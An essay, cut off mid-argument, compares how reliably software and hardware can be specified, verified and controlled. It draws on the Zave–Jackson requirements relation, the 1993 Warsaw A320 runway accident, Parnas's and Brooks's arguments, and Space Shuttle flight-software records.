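# Can software-intensive systems be verified and controlled as reliably as hardware?

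## What is being compared, and what it means to specify, verify and control

Since at least 1970, engineers have argued over whether people can specify, check and control a system run by software as reliably as they can physical equipment. The argument was first about programs that people wrote line by line, and it now also covers systems that learn their task from examples.

In 1970, Winston Royce made an early attempt to quantify the difference between specifying hardware and software, in *Managing the Development of Large Software Systems*. Royce had spent years developing software for planning spacecraft missions and analysing their flights. He expected a 30-page specification to be detailed enough to control the purchase of a 5-million-dollar hardware device. For 5 million dollars of software, he estimated that comparable control would take about 1,500 pages.

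That is a ratio of fifty to one, and it is one engineer's estimate. Royce reported no count of real specifications and did not name the device he had in mind. The two documents also probably do different jobs. Royce explained that until coding begins, a software project's documents are both its specification and its design, whereas thirty pages for a device presumably leave most of the design to the manufacturer's drawings. Part of the difference may therefore reflect only what people write down in each document. Royce did think software itself was awkward, however. He wrote that engineers first experience a large program's timing, storage and data transfers when they test it, and that no standard equations of physics predict them. He also observed that what a software design will do remains open to wide interpretation even after everyone has agreed on it. David Parnas and Frederick Brooks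 later gave fuller reasons for thinking software is inherently harder.

### Software-intensive systems and two kinds of hardware

A software-intensive system is one whose behaviour depends mostly on software. It includes the devices, users and surroundings as well as the software, because a program does nothing until it runs on a computer, and the computer is no use until it supports something people do (Easterbrook, 2004, *What is Requirements Engineering?*). Designing a new air traffic control system, for example, also means designing the controllers' roles and how they coordinate.

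Plenty of software has a simpler purpose than that. A compiler, which translates a program into instructions that a processor can run, may be very complicated inside, but its users agree on what it is for, and it has a stable, standard interface. Easterbrook calls such programs software devices and reserves the word "system" for cases where human activity and the program shape each other. A fair comparison with hardware has to take this distinction into account, because comparing a hospital's record system with a bolt would bias the result against software, while comparing a sorting routine with a jet engine would bias it in software's favor.

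"Hardware" is also ambiguous. It can mean mechanical and analogue equipment, such as pumps, brakes, cables and amplifiers. These parts wear and break, and nobody can list all the ways they might fail. Michael Jackson (2006), in *What can we expect from program verification?*, gives the example of a hotel lift. The power can fail, the motor can burn out, the cable can break, and a switch or floor sensor can malfunction. He sees no limit to the possible failures.

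But "hardware" can also mean digital chips, whose designers work hard to make a messy electrical signal count as either 0 or 1. Jackson therefore considers correct formal reasoning about programs fully reliable in this domain, a claim no one would make about a lift cable. Yet a chip's design is also logic with a vast number of internal states, and a mistake in it can stay hidden much as a programming mistake can. So someone who claims that software lags behind hardware may mean that a brake controller is harder to trust than the brake, or that a program is harder to trust than the processor it runs on. Evidence about brakes can't settle the second claim.

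### What it takes for a system to do what people want

In the 1990s Jackson and the computer scientist Pamela Zave worked out a way of separating what people want from what a machine does. Zave traces the work from a joint paper of 1992 to its mature form, *Four dark corners of requirements engineering*, in 1997. The central relation fits on one line:

D, S ⊢ R

R is the requirement, a condition in the world that people want the system to bring about. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, locates it in the environment, outside the machine. S is the specification, which states how the machine must behave at its boundary with the world. By Jackson's definition, it gives a programmer enough information to build the machine without learning more about the environment. D stands for the domain assumptions, statements about the world that must be true for the specified behaviour to satisfy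 the requirement. The sign ⊢ means that what is on its right follows logically from what is on its left, so if the world is as D describes it and the machine behaves as S prescribes, R holds.

D is needed because a machine has access to very little of the world. *What are requirements?* (Easterbrook, 2004) uses the example of a locked door. The requirement is that only authorised people enter. A computer can't sense whether someone is authorised, but it can sense a typed password, so the specification is that the door unlocks when someone types a valid one. Meeting the specification satisfies the requirement only if authorised people have passwords, remember them and keep them secret. These assumptions may hold in an office, but they fail in a care home where residents share passwords because they can't remember their own, so the same lock with the same program no longer meets the requirement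 there.

Verification means checking whether the program meets S. If S is precise enough, the result does not depend on anyone's opinion, and a computer can do much of the checking. The strongest form of verification is a formal proof, a machine-checked mathematical argument that covers every case in the model. Validation means checking whether meeting S would give people what they need, and so whether D is true and whether R is what they want. No proof can answer those questions, because they require comparing a description with the world, and informed people may disagree about the world.

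Easterbrook also counts the logical step from D and S to R as verification, because a computer could check it too, given a precise enough D and R. He adds that such precision is hard to achieve, so people usually check the step by hand, if at all. Usage isn't settled, however, and the course slides *A reference model for requirements engineering* (Godfrey, Berry and Trefler, 2023) call the whole relation the Zave–Jackson Validation Formula.

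For some tasks these distinctions hardly matter. Jackson's example is computing a convex hull, the smallest convex shape that encloses a set of points. The subject is mathematical, so the assumptions are theorems and a proof covers nearly everything one could want. The distinctions matter more for a storm-surge barrier that takes eleven hours to move and should close only when people expect dangerous tides and weather eleven hours ahead. A formal requirement would have to define which tides are dangerous and how sure the forecast must be. Jackson thinks developers may find it impossible to formalise such a requirement in detail.

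Even traffic lights can be hard to specify. At a plain crossroads, the specification is short: the two directions take turns, both show red for a set time in between, and they never show green together. At a large junction with pedestrian buttons and sensors under the road, the specification can't be understood without descriptions of the road layout, the density of traffic and how long people take to cross. The requirement is orderly, safe traffic, which depends on what happens among drivers and pedestrians, but the program directly controls only the wires to the lights.

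Jackson still sees a use for proof in such systems. Engineers can state their assumptions about roads and drivers formally and use the same tools that check the program to find out whether S follows from those assumptions. But the tools cannot show that drivers behave as assumed.

Some assumptions deserve more trust than others. Van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, separates properties that hold by natural law from hypotheses that usually hold (nobody uses a handbrake below −50°) and from expectations, which prescribe behavior by people or other equipment that the machine cannot enforce. His running example is an automatic handbrake that releases when the engine speed rises, because a driver who wants to set off presses the accelerator. But engine speed also rises when the air conditioner starts, so a controller that met this specification perfectly could release the brake when the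 driver only wanted to cool the car.

### The Warsaw landing of 1993

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 with 64 passengers and 6 crew landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, rolled off the end of the runway and struck an embankment. The instructor in the right-hand seat and one passenger died. The accident has become a standard example of a false domain assumption, and the official inquiry, Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994), contains enough detail to analyse it.

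An A320 slows down after landing with wheel brakes, ground spoilers (panels on the wings that rise to destroy lift) and thrust reversers, which redirect the engines' thrust forwards. Reverse thrust in flight is especially dangerous, so the designers locked the reversers and spoilers until the aircraft's systems detected a landing. The systems could not detect a landing directly, but they could measure the compression of the shock absorbers in the two main landing gear legs and the speed of the wheels. The specification below comes from the report, while the requirement and assumptions are a reconstruction of what would explain it.

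- R: on the runway, the crew can deploy the reversers and spoilers at once. In the air, nobody can.
- S for the reversers: once selected, they deploy if and only if the shock absorbers on both main legs are compressed. Compressing one takes a load of at least 6,300 kg.
- S for the spoilers: once selected, they extend if both shock absorbers are compressed, or if the wheels on both main legs are turning faster than 72 knots.
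- D for the reversers: both shock absorbers are compressed if and only if the aircraft is on the runway.
- D for the spoilers: an aircraft that has just landed has either its weight on both main legs or the wheels on both turning fast, and an aircraft in the air has neither.

The assumption for the reversers has two halves, and each supports a different half of the requirement. If the struts are compressed only when the aircraft is on the runway, then given S the reversers never deploy in the air. If the struts are compressed whenever the aircraft is on the runway, then given S the reversers are available as soon as it lands. At Warsaw the first half held and the second failed.

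The tower had warned the crew of windshear, a sudden change of wind along the approach, so they flew faster than normal. They also banked slightly to the right against a crosswind. At 15:33:48 the right main leg touched the runway, 770 metres past its threshold, at an airspeed of 151.5 knots. The investigators would have expected about 130 knots for the aircraft's weight. At the higher speed the wings were still carrying much of the load. The crew thought the aircraft had fully landed, tried the wheel brakes without effect, and moved the reverser levers to full at 15:33:52. The recorder did not register the left leg as down until 15:33:57, when the aircraft was 1,525 metres along the 2,800-metre runway.

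For those nine seconds, the aircraft was on the runway as far as the crew could tell, but its struts were not both compressed. As S prescribed, the software kept the reversers and spoilers locked until the left strut compressed, then released them. The spoilers were fully up two seconds later, and the reversers reached full power three seconds after that. The aircraft crossed the end of the runway at 72 knots. The investigators found the aircraft serviceable and listed no malfunction of the braking logic. The program would have passed a test against its specification.

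Textbooks tend to blame water on the runway. In Easterbrook's version, taken from Jackson, reverse thrust depends on pulses from turning wheels, and the false assumption is that an aircraft's wheels turn whenever it is moving on the runway. The actual reverser logic did not use wheel speed, and the reversers stayed locked because of the aircraft's speed, bank and remaining lift. Water matters to the spoilers' alternative condition because a tyre riding on a film of water (aquaplaning) may not spin up as it would on dry concrete. The Main Commission thought that aquaplaning had probably begun with the rollout, helped by the high speed and heavy wear on three of the four main tyres. The wheel brakes, which also depended on wheel rotation, started working about four seconds after the left leg came down. The wet runway therefore helped make D false, but the fast, lopsided touchdown contributed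 at least as much.

The aircraft covered about 755 metres between the two touchdowns. At the average deceleration it later achieved, it would have needed roughly 310 metres more than the runway had left to stop. Earlier braking may therefore have been enough, but this is not certain because an aircraft that is still partly flying brakes poorly.

The investigators named the crew's decisions as the cause. The tailwind at touchdown was about 18 knots, above the permitted 10, and they judged that abandoning the landing was justified and still possible. They treated the design of the braking system as something that had affected the crew's actions. RVS, Peter Ladkin's research group at Bielefeld, weighs the design differently. It says its causal analysis identifies fundamental factors that the inquiry mentioned but left out of its list of causes.

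The two accounts are less opposed than they look when put in terms of D, S ⊢ R. The braking logic relied on an expectation, in van Lamsweerde's sense, that crews would land near the normal speed and within the wind limit. This crew did not, partly because they followed instructions. Lufthansa's manual allowed crews to add up to 20 knots in windshear, if the runway was long enough, and hold the extra speed until just before touchdown. The procedure was a sensible precaution against windshear, but it undermined an assumption on which the protection against another hazard depended.

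On control, the investigators also found that the crew could not override the lock in an emergency, and they recommended that Airbus study a way to make this possible. But with an override, the other half of the requirement, no reverse thrust in the air, would depend on the pilots' belief that they had landed. At Warsaw the pilots wrongly believed that both main legs were down.

### Random failures and design faults

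A second braking computer would not have helped, because it would have had the same design fault. A design fault is a mistake in the design, so every copy contains it and every copy fails when the conditions that trigger it occur. A random failure, by contrast, comes from wear, damage or chance, and affects copies of a part separately. When one lift motor burns out, the motor beside it usually keeps working.

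Spare copies are a very good remedy for random failures. Suppose that a part fails at random on one flight in 1,000, and that the aircraft carries two of them, either of which is enough. If the failures are independent, both will fail on the same flight about once in a million flights, and with three copies the figure is once in a billion. Now suppose that the part also has a design fault, and that the conditions which trigger it arise on one flight in 10,000. When they do, all the copies fail together. Writing p for the chance of a random failure, q for the chance of the triggering conditions and n for the number of copies, the chance of losing them all is roughly

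pⁿ + q

Adding copies shrinks pⁿ very quickly but does not change q. In this example, the second copy reduces the total from about 11 in 10,000 to about 1 in 10,000, and the third makes almost no difference.

Programs don't wear out, so nearly all their failures come from design faults, although the computers that run them can fail at random. Mechanical equipment and chips can fail in both ways. A bracket designed too thin, for example, is a design fault repeated on every aircraft. These systems differ in the proportion of each kind of failure, which affects how much reliability an engineer can gain by adding spares.

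At Warsaw, a second computer would have read the same uncompressed strut and kept the same lock in place. A second program written from scratch by another team would not have helped either, provided both teams had worked correctly from the same specification, S. The mistake was that S did not match the world, so any program that met S would have had the same fault.

### Three questions in one

Whether people can verify and control software-intensive systems as reliably as hardware is therefore at least three questions, and the answers need not agree.

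Specifying what we want requires requirements (R) that people would still accept on seeing them fulfilled, a specification (S) precise enough to check against, and written domain assumptions (D). Royce's 1,500 pages are an estimate of how much documentation this takes. Even "on the runway" is vague when one landing-gear leg is on the ground and the other is barely loaded.

The question in verification is how far proof, testing and experience in use can show that the program meets S, and how much we can learn from them about R, and the evidence needed is different for a chip and a brake.

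Control means keeping R satisfied after delivery, or stopping the system if it no longer is. D can be true at delivery but become false within a few years. Easterbrook expects this because new technology changes the activities it enters and people find their own ways of using it. Updates also change the program, as does any learning after release. Someone then has to notice that the argument from D and S to R no longer holds, and must still have the time and the means to intervene. The Warsaw crew noticed within seconds that the brakes were not working, but had no means of releasing the lock.

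## The view that software is harder by its nature

Parnas (1985), in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, argued that software is less reliable than other engineering products because of a fundamental difference that better technology will not remove. He submitted the argument as eight short essays when he resigned from a panel that advised the US government on computing for missile defence. He did not object to military work. He had spent more than twenty years on software research, including over eight on programs for military aircraft, and had concluded that even the best programmers could not avoid major bugs. His argument is partly about the number of situations a program can get into and partly about how people find out what it ought to do.

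### Continuity, repetition and the number of states

Parnas starts with analogue systems, whose behaviour engineers can describe with continuous functions. Within their operating range, he says, such systems hold "no hidden surprises", because a small change in input makes a small change in output. Easterbrook (2004), in *What is Engineering?*, gives the example of a steel beam, which bends a little further in the same direction under a little more load. For a margin of safety, an engineer can choose a beam that would carry two or three times the expected maximum. But a slightly different input can make a program behave very differently, and doubling the load has no meaning for a program.

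Continuity by itself promises less than Parnas claimed. A double pendulum moves continuously, yet two pendulums released from almost the same position soon swing quite differently. An engineer also needs a limit on how steeply the output can change. If f(x) is the deflection of a beam under load x, and L is that limit, then

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L|x − y|

Suppose that L, the most that deflection can change per tonne of load, is 2 millimetres, and that engineers measure the deflection at every whole tonne. Any load in between is at most half a tonne from one they have tested, so a few dozen measurements are enough to predict the deflection at infinitely many loads to within 1 millimetre. Programs usually have no such limit on how much a small change in input can change the output. With the struts of the Warsaw A320 uncompressed, the spoilers would stay locked at a wheel speed of 71 knots but be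 released at 73. The designers intended that jump, but a programmer can put one at the wrong value by mistake, and tests well to either side of the mistake will not reveal it.

Digital devices also change in jumps, and engineers built reliable ones long before computers. Parnas explains that these devices had few states. A state is one complete setting of everything in the device that can vary, so three on-off switches have eight states, and an engineer can test them all. Computers have far too many states for that, but manufacturers build them from many copies of small circuits that engineers can test exhaustively. Parnas acknowledged that computer hardware sometimes has design errors, usually in the parts that do not repeat, but he considered them exceptional. Software has vastly more states than those parts, and its structure is seldom repetitive.

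A circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers shows how much repetition helps. It has 129 binary inputs, 64 for each number and one for a carry from an earlier addition, so there are 2¹²⁹ possible combinations, or about 6.8 × 10³⁸. At a million tests a second, trying them all would take about 2 × 10²⁵ years. But an engineer can build the adder from 64 identical cells, each of which handles one column of the sum, as in addition on paper. The cell for column i takes a digit from each number, aᵢ and bᵢ, and the carry cᵢ from the column to its right. It produces a digit of the answer, sᵢ, and a carry for the next column, cᵢ₊₁. With three binary inputs, the cell has only eight combinations to check, and in each of them a correct cell satisfies

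aᵢ + bᵢ + cᵢ = sᵢ + 2cᵢ₊₁

Now multiply each column's equation by its place value, 2ⁱ, and add up all 64. Every carry between two cells appears once on each side and cancels. Writing A and B for the two numbers and S for the 64-bit answer, what is left is

A + B + c₀ = S + 2⁶⁴c₆₄

which is what it means to add correctly. Eight checks on one cell, together with a check that each carry goes to the next cell, therefore cover all 2¹²⁹ cases of the design. (A factory still has to test each chip, because any copy of a cell may have a manufacturing defect.)

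A program with 60 independent two-way branches, points where a condition determines which of two things it does, has 2⁶⁰ possible paths, or about 1.15 × 10¹⁸. Testing them all at a million paths a second would take some 36,500 years. If the branches deal with 60 different matters, checking one provides no information about the other 59. Even a test of every path would be incomplete, since a path that divides by a number may work for every value except zero. *Evaluation of safety-critical software* (Parnas, van Schouwen and Kwan, 1990) addresses the problem of testing software for reliability and trustworthiness. *Evaluation of Software Dependability* (Littlewood, 1996) cites it among several papers to support the point that establishing very high reliability by testing would take an astronomically long time.

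The comparison is a little unfair to software, because programmers usually merge similar parts into one when they notice them. A programmer would write the adder as a single cell inside a loop that runs 64 times, and the same cancellation of carries would prove the loop correct. The repetition would then occur only when the program runs, not in its text. The argument still applies to the 60 branches that really do differ, but many of those come from the task. A tax program has a branch for each exemption in the law, and a chip built to calculate the same tax would need the same distinctions. Software makes such distinctions easy to include, so people attempt tasks that have many more of them.

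### Dividing a program into modules

Parnas himself raised an obvious reply, which is to break the program into small parts. How much this helps depends on how much the parts affect one another. Suppose the 60 branches fall into six modules of ten. If the modules do not affect one another, there are only 6 × 2¹⁰ = 6,144 paths to check, which takes less than a hundredth of a second. If each module can pass any of 16 conditions to the next, the first module still has 1,024 paths, but each of the other five needs checking on its 1,024 paths under all 16 conditions. That brings the total to 82,944, which still takes less than a tenth of a second. But if every module can depend on every branch before it, the total is again 2⁶⁰.

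Good modular structure makes the number of states manageable, as long as engineers know everything that passes between modules. Parnas agreed that a properly built module has few enough cases to analyze completely. But he doubted that this was true of a whole system, because a real system has many different modules and people cannot grasp all the conditions that arise when they interact. Physical failures usually affect nearby parts first, but distance gives little protection from software errors. Easterbrook notes that a small error in a data file on Earth led to the loss of NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter as it approached Mars.

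Mathematical logic can handle jumps, and many researchers hoped it would let them analyze software as reliably as continuous mathematics lets engineers analyze beams. Parnas answered that the formulas grew so complicated that they were often harder to understand than the program. The proofs he had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines, all for neatly defined mathematical tasks. This evidence is weaker than his argument about continuity because it depends on the tools of 1985, and researchers have since proved much larger programs correct. He also complained that most programmers could not use even the existing mathematical tools, but this is a complaint about education, which people who blame the gap on method and money can fully accept.

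In 1977 two US Navy laboratories asked him to demonstrate the academic methods by building a second version of one of the Navy's real-time programs, which must respond by fixed deadlines. He expected the project to take two to four years, but it was still going in 1985. His team had shown that they could write a complete requirements document, divide the program into modules and specify each module precisely. They had not yet shown that the resulting code was reliable and met its limits on time and memory. Much of the trouble lay in deciding what each module should reveal to the others. For instance, the team found it unexpectedly hard to keep the mathematical model of the Earth's shape inside one module, because nobody had designed such a module before and they had no experience with such models.

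Dividing a program into parts means working with many small specifications instead of one enormous set of states. Each specification has to be right, and Parnas found that people write good ones only for the kinds of parts they already understand.

### Four properties of software

Brooks (1986), in *No Silver Bullet*, also thought the hard part of building software was specifying, designing and testing the idea behind a program, and that expressing the idea in a programming language was easier. He called difficulties in the idea essential and those in its expression accidental, and argued that past improvements, such as better programming languages, had mostly removed accidental ones. If accidental work takes up a fraction a of all effort, eliminating it multiplies productivity by at most 1/(1 − a). A tenfold gain would therefore require accidental work to be at least nine-tenths of the total,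 and Brooks doubted that so much was left.

He attributed the essential difficulty to four properties, the first being complexity. Programmers merge similar parts, so a larger program has more distinct parts, and these interact. Ten parts form 45 pairs and twenty form 190, so the number of possible interactions grows much faster than the program. Physicists make progress by leaving details out of their models, but the details left out of a model of a program may be essential.

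Brooks used "conformity" to mean that software has to fit arrangements other people have made, often for unrelated reasons. A payroll program must follow the tax rules of each country and the file format of each bank, and redesigning the program will not simplify those rules or formats.

Changeability is the constant pressure to alter software after delivery. Users who like a program try it on cases beyond its original purpose, and successful programs outlive the machines they first ran on and have to be adapted to new ones. Buildings face less of this pressure because everyone can see that moving a wall is expensive.

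Finally, software is invisible. An architect and a client can notice a missing door on a floor plan, but a program needs several diagrams to show the order of its steps, how its data moves and which parts depend on others, and these do not combine into one picture.

Invisibility and ease of change are properties of software itself. The need to conform comes mostly from the surrounding institutions, and a chip that ran the payroll would have to conform just as much. Complexity comes partly from the software and partly from those institutions. Brooks argued from experience and did not measure how much each property adds to unreliability. He also thought hardware was the exception, since no other technology had improved its ratio of performance to price a millionfold in thirty years. He credited those gains to a change in computer manufacturing, so they don't show that specifying what a computer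 should do had become easier.

### When people can settle the requirements in advance

Even with a sound method for writing requirements down, people must first decide what the requirements are. Parnas thought this was easy only for people who had built a similar system before, and that others often could not decide until they had a working version to try. Brooks made much the same observation and therefore recommended building quick prototypes to help establish the requirements.

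Missile defence was close to the worst case. The software had to recognise and track targets and tell them apart from decoys, although nobody could know for certain before the battle what the flight characteristics of the targets or the characteristics of the decoys would be. Parnas doubted that any human expert could do this reliably, so there was no one whose methods the programmers could copy. The enemy might also destroy an unpredictable part of the network of computers, sensors and weapons. In the notation D, S ⊢ R, the domain assumptions D were largely about an opponent who had good reason to make them false. Parnas therefore said that no one had the information to write a specification they could trust. Proving that a program met a specification they could not trust would not have shown that it could stop the missiles.

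Ordinary military software also begins with mistaken assumptions, but its makers can correct them. Parnas recalled that programmers travelled to Navy ships by helicopter and that there were debugging notes on the walls of trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam. A missile shield would get no realistic test before its first use, and the war might last only an hour or so, leaving little time for corrections.

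These are strong reasons for distrusting that project, but few of them are about software itself. If engineers had somehow controlled the shield with analogue circuits, they would still have faced unknown decoys and had no rehearsal. Software is relevant because no one could seriously have proposed the system without computers.

### Programs that change the world they serve

Sometimes the requirements move because people start using the program. Lehman (1980), in *Programs, Life Cycles, and Laws of Software Evolution*, sorted programs by their relation to their surroundings. Herraiz, Rodriguez and colleagues (2013), in *The Evolution of the Laws of Software Evolution*, explain his three classes:

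- S-type programs implement a fixed specification. Once such a program meets it, the work is finished.
- P-type programs tackle a problem that people can state but cannot solve exactly with the computing power they have, so the program has to approximate. Choosing the best move in chess is an example. The problem stays the same while people's understanding of it improves.
- E-type programs carry out or support some human activity. The activity changes over time, and introducing the program is one of the things that changes it.

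Navigation software is E-type. If it sends drivers down a side street because traffic there is light, those drivers add traffic and make the assumption behind the route false.

Lehman reported that about 70 per cent of US spending on programs in 1977 went on maintenance, in which he included improvements and extensions as well as repairs. The figure fits his account, but it does not show how much of the change came from such feedback. He also proposed general laws of how programs evolve, and based the first version on a single operating system, IBM's OS/360. Herraiz and colleagues found that later studies disagreed about the laws, especially for open-source software. This dispute does not affect the three classes, because they are definitions.

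However, they do not set software sharply apart from hardware. A new motorway also attracts traffic that its planners did not count. *Programs, life cycles, and laws of software evolution* (2020), a blog summary of the paper, also quotes Lehman's claim that engineers can always keep dividing an E-type or P-type system until every module is S-type. If he is right, each module can have a fixed specification even though the purpose of the whole system keeps changing. Engineers could then prove every module correct, but they would still have to keep deciding which modules they want.

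### Models and the world

On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large group of missiles approaching from the Soviet Union. Its radar had picked up reflections from the rising moon. The people who met to assess the threat did not believe the report, partly because the system was new and partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York.

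Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, used the incident to explain what a proof about a program leaves out. Designers begin with a model, a simplified account of the part of the world that concerns them, and base both the program and its specification on it. A proof then shows that the program and the specification agree. The designers at Thule had not thought of the moon, so it would have been missing from both, and a proof would still have succeeded. Smith wanted computer scientists to call such a result "relative consistency" instead of "correctness". He added that simulations have the same limit because they rely on the same sort of model.

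Even in arithmetic, a specification can fail to state completely what its author reasonably wants. Smith imagines one for splitting a number C into factors, which requires a program to produce A and B such that A × B = C. Given 14, a program that meets it may return 1 and 14. The author then rules out 1, and the program returns −1 and −14. Requiring whole numbers greater than 1 would exclude that answer too, but then no program could meet the specification for 13, which has no such factors.

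Smith's other example is a refrigerator. A buyer might specify its temperature, power consumption, price and volume without mentioning that it should not throw objects across the room when someone opens the door. A customer might put a hot toaster inside and complain that the temperature went outside the specified range. Nobody can list all such conditions, but legal contracts work because the people who read them share common sense.

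The refrigerator example counts against part of the view it is meant to support, because a refrigerator is hardware. Mechanical equipment also has incomplete specifications and false domain assumptions, as Jackson's hotel lift example shows. But Smith argues that computers depend on models more than other machines do, because a computer acts on an explicit description of the world that its makers have stored in it. A refrigerator can cool milk without a description of it, whereas the Thule system had to classify a radar signal as missiles or something else, and its makers had not included the moon among the choices.

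### Hard problems and complicated solutions

Littlewood distinguishes the complexity of a problem from the complexity of the program that solves it. A payroll program may contain thousands of rules, but its author can look most of them up. The rule that locked the A320's reversers was very short, but detecting a landing was a hard problem. Simplifying a program makes it easier to verify, but doesn't necessarily clarify what it should do. Littlewood warns that no one has a good way to measure either kind of complexity. The proposed measures of program complexity mostly measure size, and researchers have found no useful relation between them and dependability.

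He considers novelty a separate source of trouble. Engineers reuse proven designs less often in software than in other fields, and they use software for things they would never attempt without it, such as flying aerodynamically unstable aircraft or running trains closer together. Easterbrook similarly distinguishes normal design from radical design. In normal design, engineers vary a device whose principles they know, such as a modern car engine. In radical design, they solve a problem for the first time, as with the first internal combustion engine. Most comparisons between software and hardware therefore compare new tasks with old ones.

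If novelty explains most of the gap, software for a familiar task should become much easier to specify and trust. This seems to have happened with compilers, which Easterbrook now counts as normal design, though he gives no failure rates. He suspects that many software-intensive systems will never become normal design.

Parnas still thought software could be used in many safety-critical applications. In *Assessment of safety-critical software in nuclear power plants*, he, Asmis and Madey argued that their approach to design and documentation makes this possible because it lets people compare a program's behaviour systematically with the engineering specifications. Canada's nuclear regulator used many of their ideas in its safety assessments. A program in a nuclear plant has the same abrupt changes in behaviour and the same lack of repeated structure as one in a missile shield, but engineers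 can run a reactor for years and learn when it needs to shut down.

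## The view that the gap comes from method and money

Parnas trusted software in a nuclear plant only if its makers worked by a strict method. Some engineers go further and think method and money explain the whole gap between software and hardware. Mark Halpern, a programmer for almost fifty years, argued this in *Buggy Software and Missile Defense* (2005), replying to Parnas's claim that nobody could make missile-defence software trustworthy. Halpern agreed that almost all commercial software has bugs, but he called software the most docile tool anyone has developed.

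He gave four reasons. Engineers can test a program without damaging it, whereas they may have to break a bracket to learn how much it will hold. They can repair a program cheaply, one piece at a time. Programs never wear out, and a program given the same inputs under the same conditions will always produce the same outputs.

Halpern blamed the bugs on people. Because software is so easy to change, its owners keep revising programs that work, and each revision makes a program as unreliable as it was before its first release. Buyers also won't pay for more reliable software. Halpern's copy of Microsoft Word cost about $200, and he guessed that thorough debugging would have raised the price to nearly $2,000, which he would probably have refused to pay. He had better evidence in a 1999 interview with Parnas, who said a manager had told him that the manager's company would be far ahead if it had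 followed a memo Parnas wrote for it in 1969. Parnas also said that the biggest gains would come from putting old ideas into practice. The interview supports Halpern's view of how much better ordinary software could be, but it doesn't settle whether the best software can match hardware.

### Comparing the same function

Parnas and his colleagues called complexity the most obvious difference between software and hardware. Halpern replied that the two can sensibly be compared only function by function. Word sometimes crashes, but he argued that it should be compared with a machine that does everything Word does without a program, which would probably be too difficult and expensive for anyone to build. He concluded that software is easier to create, easier to test and more reliable for functions like these.

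Halpern's comparison is a thought experiment, as he said himself, and he chose an example that favors his view. The comparison is convincing for elaborate functions, which hardly exist in hardware, but he gave no reason to expect the same result for simple ones. A pressure relief valve, for example, opens because the pressure lifts it. A software version would need a sensor, a processor, a motor and a program, and it is hard to see why it would be more reliable.

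### What share of failures comes from bugs

John McCarthy (1985), in *Statement on SDI*, had already suggested a way to replace such arguments with data. SDI was the Strategic Defense Initiative, the missile-defence programme that Parnas had refused to work on. In these draft notes McCarthy, a computer scientist at Stanford, first asserted that programming errors had caused far fewer failures in the space programme than hardware had. Then it occurred to him that someone could check. He proposed four questions about earlier large systems:

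- What fraction of system failures came from program bugs?
- What fraction of delays came from program bugs?
- What fraction of cost overruns came from underestimating the cost of software?
- What fraction of the total cost was software?

He had no answers, only an impression from newspapers that hardware caused nearly all the failures, delays and overruns. He inferred that a project that depended more on software could afford to spend much more on it.

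A share of failures is a poor measure of reliability. If a programme has 95 hardware failures and 5 software failures, software's share is 5 per cent. If better parts then reduce the hardware failures to 5, software's share rises to half, even though the software has not changed. Spare parts also mask many random failures, but not design faults.

NASA's risk estimates for the Space Shuttle partly answer his first question. James Orr, who tested the software and contributed to the analysis, reports them in *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors* (2015). For the first flight, in 1981, NASA put the risk of losing the crew and vehicle at 1 in 12, and the risk of losing them to a software error during ascent at 1 in 600. Near the end of the programme, the figures were 1 in 90 and 1 in 4,400. Software's share of the risk was about 2 per cent both times, so McCarthy's impression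 was roughly right here. But these are estimates from a model, and software errors still ranked seventh among the risks for the first flight and sixth in the later estimate.

### The Space Shuttle flight software

The Shuttle is the best test of Halpern's view because its software had a rich buyer and human lives depended on it. IBM wrote the main program of about 400,000 lines. Four computers ran identical copies and compared results every few milliseconds. A fifth ran a backup program of about 90,000 lines, written separately by Rockwell, and the astronauts could switch to it if the main program failed.

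The National Research Council's *Statistical Software Engineering* (1996) describes how the group worked. About 275 people supported the software. They inspected it at every stage and recorded every fault, including those they caught before the code was written. They removed each fault, identified its root cause, corrected the weakness in their process that had let it through, and searched the rest of the program for similar faults. NASA then had six to nine months to test each new version with the flight hardware before it flew.

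Orr reports that before the first flight, the team confirmed 2,764 errors in the versions it had released for testing and training. Based on later experience, he estimates that about 55 of them could have killed a crew. From 1981 on, the team released 17 more coding errors of that severity. Engineers found all 17 on the ground, ten by running the software and seven by analysing it. Crews had flown with six of them, most recently in 1986.

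One of the six was discovered in September 1981, when the crew of the second mission rehearsed an emergency landing in Spain with all three main engines out. In the rehearsal, the third engine failed about a second after the second, which restarted a routine before it had finished setting up. The routine jumped into unrelated code, and all four computers froze together. The crew switched to the backup, but the same error had been on board during the first mission.

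Fishman (1996), in *They Write the Right Stuff*, nevertheless called the software bug-free and reported just 17 errors across its last 11 versions. That count includes only errors that people had noticed. Orr says that at the time of the Challenger accident in January 1986, the program contained more than 300 errors that the team would discover over the next 25 years. The team's achievement was to keep the dangerous errors from doing harm. The astronaut Mike Mullane, in *Amazing Stories* (2015), points out that no crew had to switch to the backup on any of the 135 missions.

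NASA's *Computers in Spaceflight* puts the cost of developing the Space Shuttle's flight software at about $200 million, against an estimate of $20 million. By the early 1990s, the software cost well over $100 million a year, according to the National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993). That is more than $200 a year per line of code, even with the backup software's lines included.

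Some of the money clearly improved the checking. Before the first flight, Orr was responsible for a test that needed 18 hours on a flight computer, but he was allowed only three hours each weekend, so one run took six or seven weeks. After 1991 the team could run at least twice as many tests at once. The Shuttle shows how good software can get, but nobody spent the same money and care on a hardware version of the same job, so there is no comparison to show whether software can be as reliable as hardware.

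The Shuttle case also casts doubt on Halpern's expectation that a government would pay for near-perfect software if the stakes were high enough. In the early 1990s, the Shuttle office planned to save $3.2 million a year, about 3 per cent of the software budget, by ending independent checks of the code. The National Research Council judged that the process would be inadequate without them, and NASA kept them. Halpern could reply that the plan reflected the failure of will he diagnoses. But if even NASA was tempted to save money this way when astronauts' lives were at stake, the necessary will may be rare.

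Repairs were not always cheap either. Zelkowitz and Rus (2004) explain that engineers had to weigh the removal of a minor defect against the risk that the correction itself would endanger the mission. Adams, in *A Framework for Understanding the Strategic Defense Initiatives' Software Debates* (1990), cites estimates that between 5 and 50 per cent of corrections introduce a new error. If r is that fraction and engineers find and fix every new error too, getting rid of one original error takes on average

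1/(1 − r)

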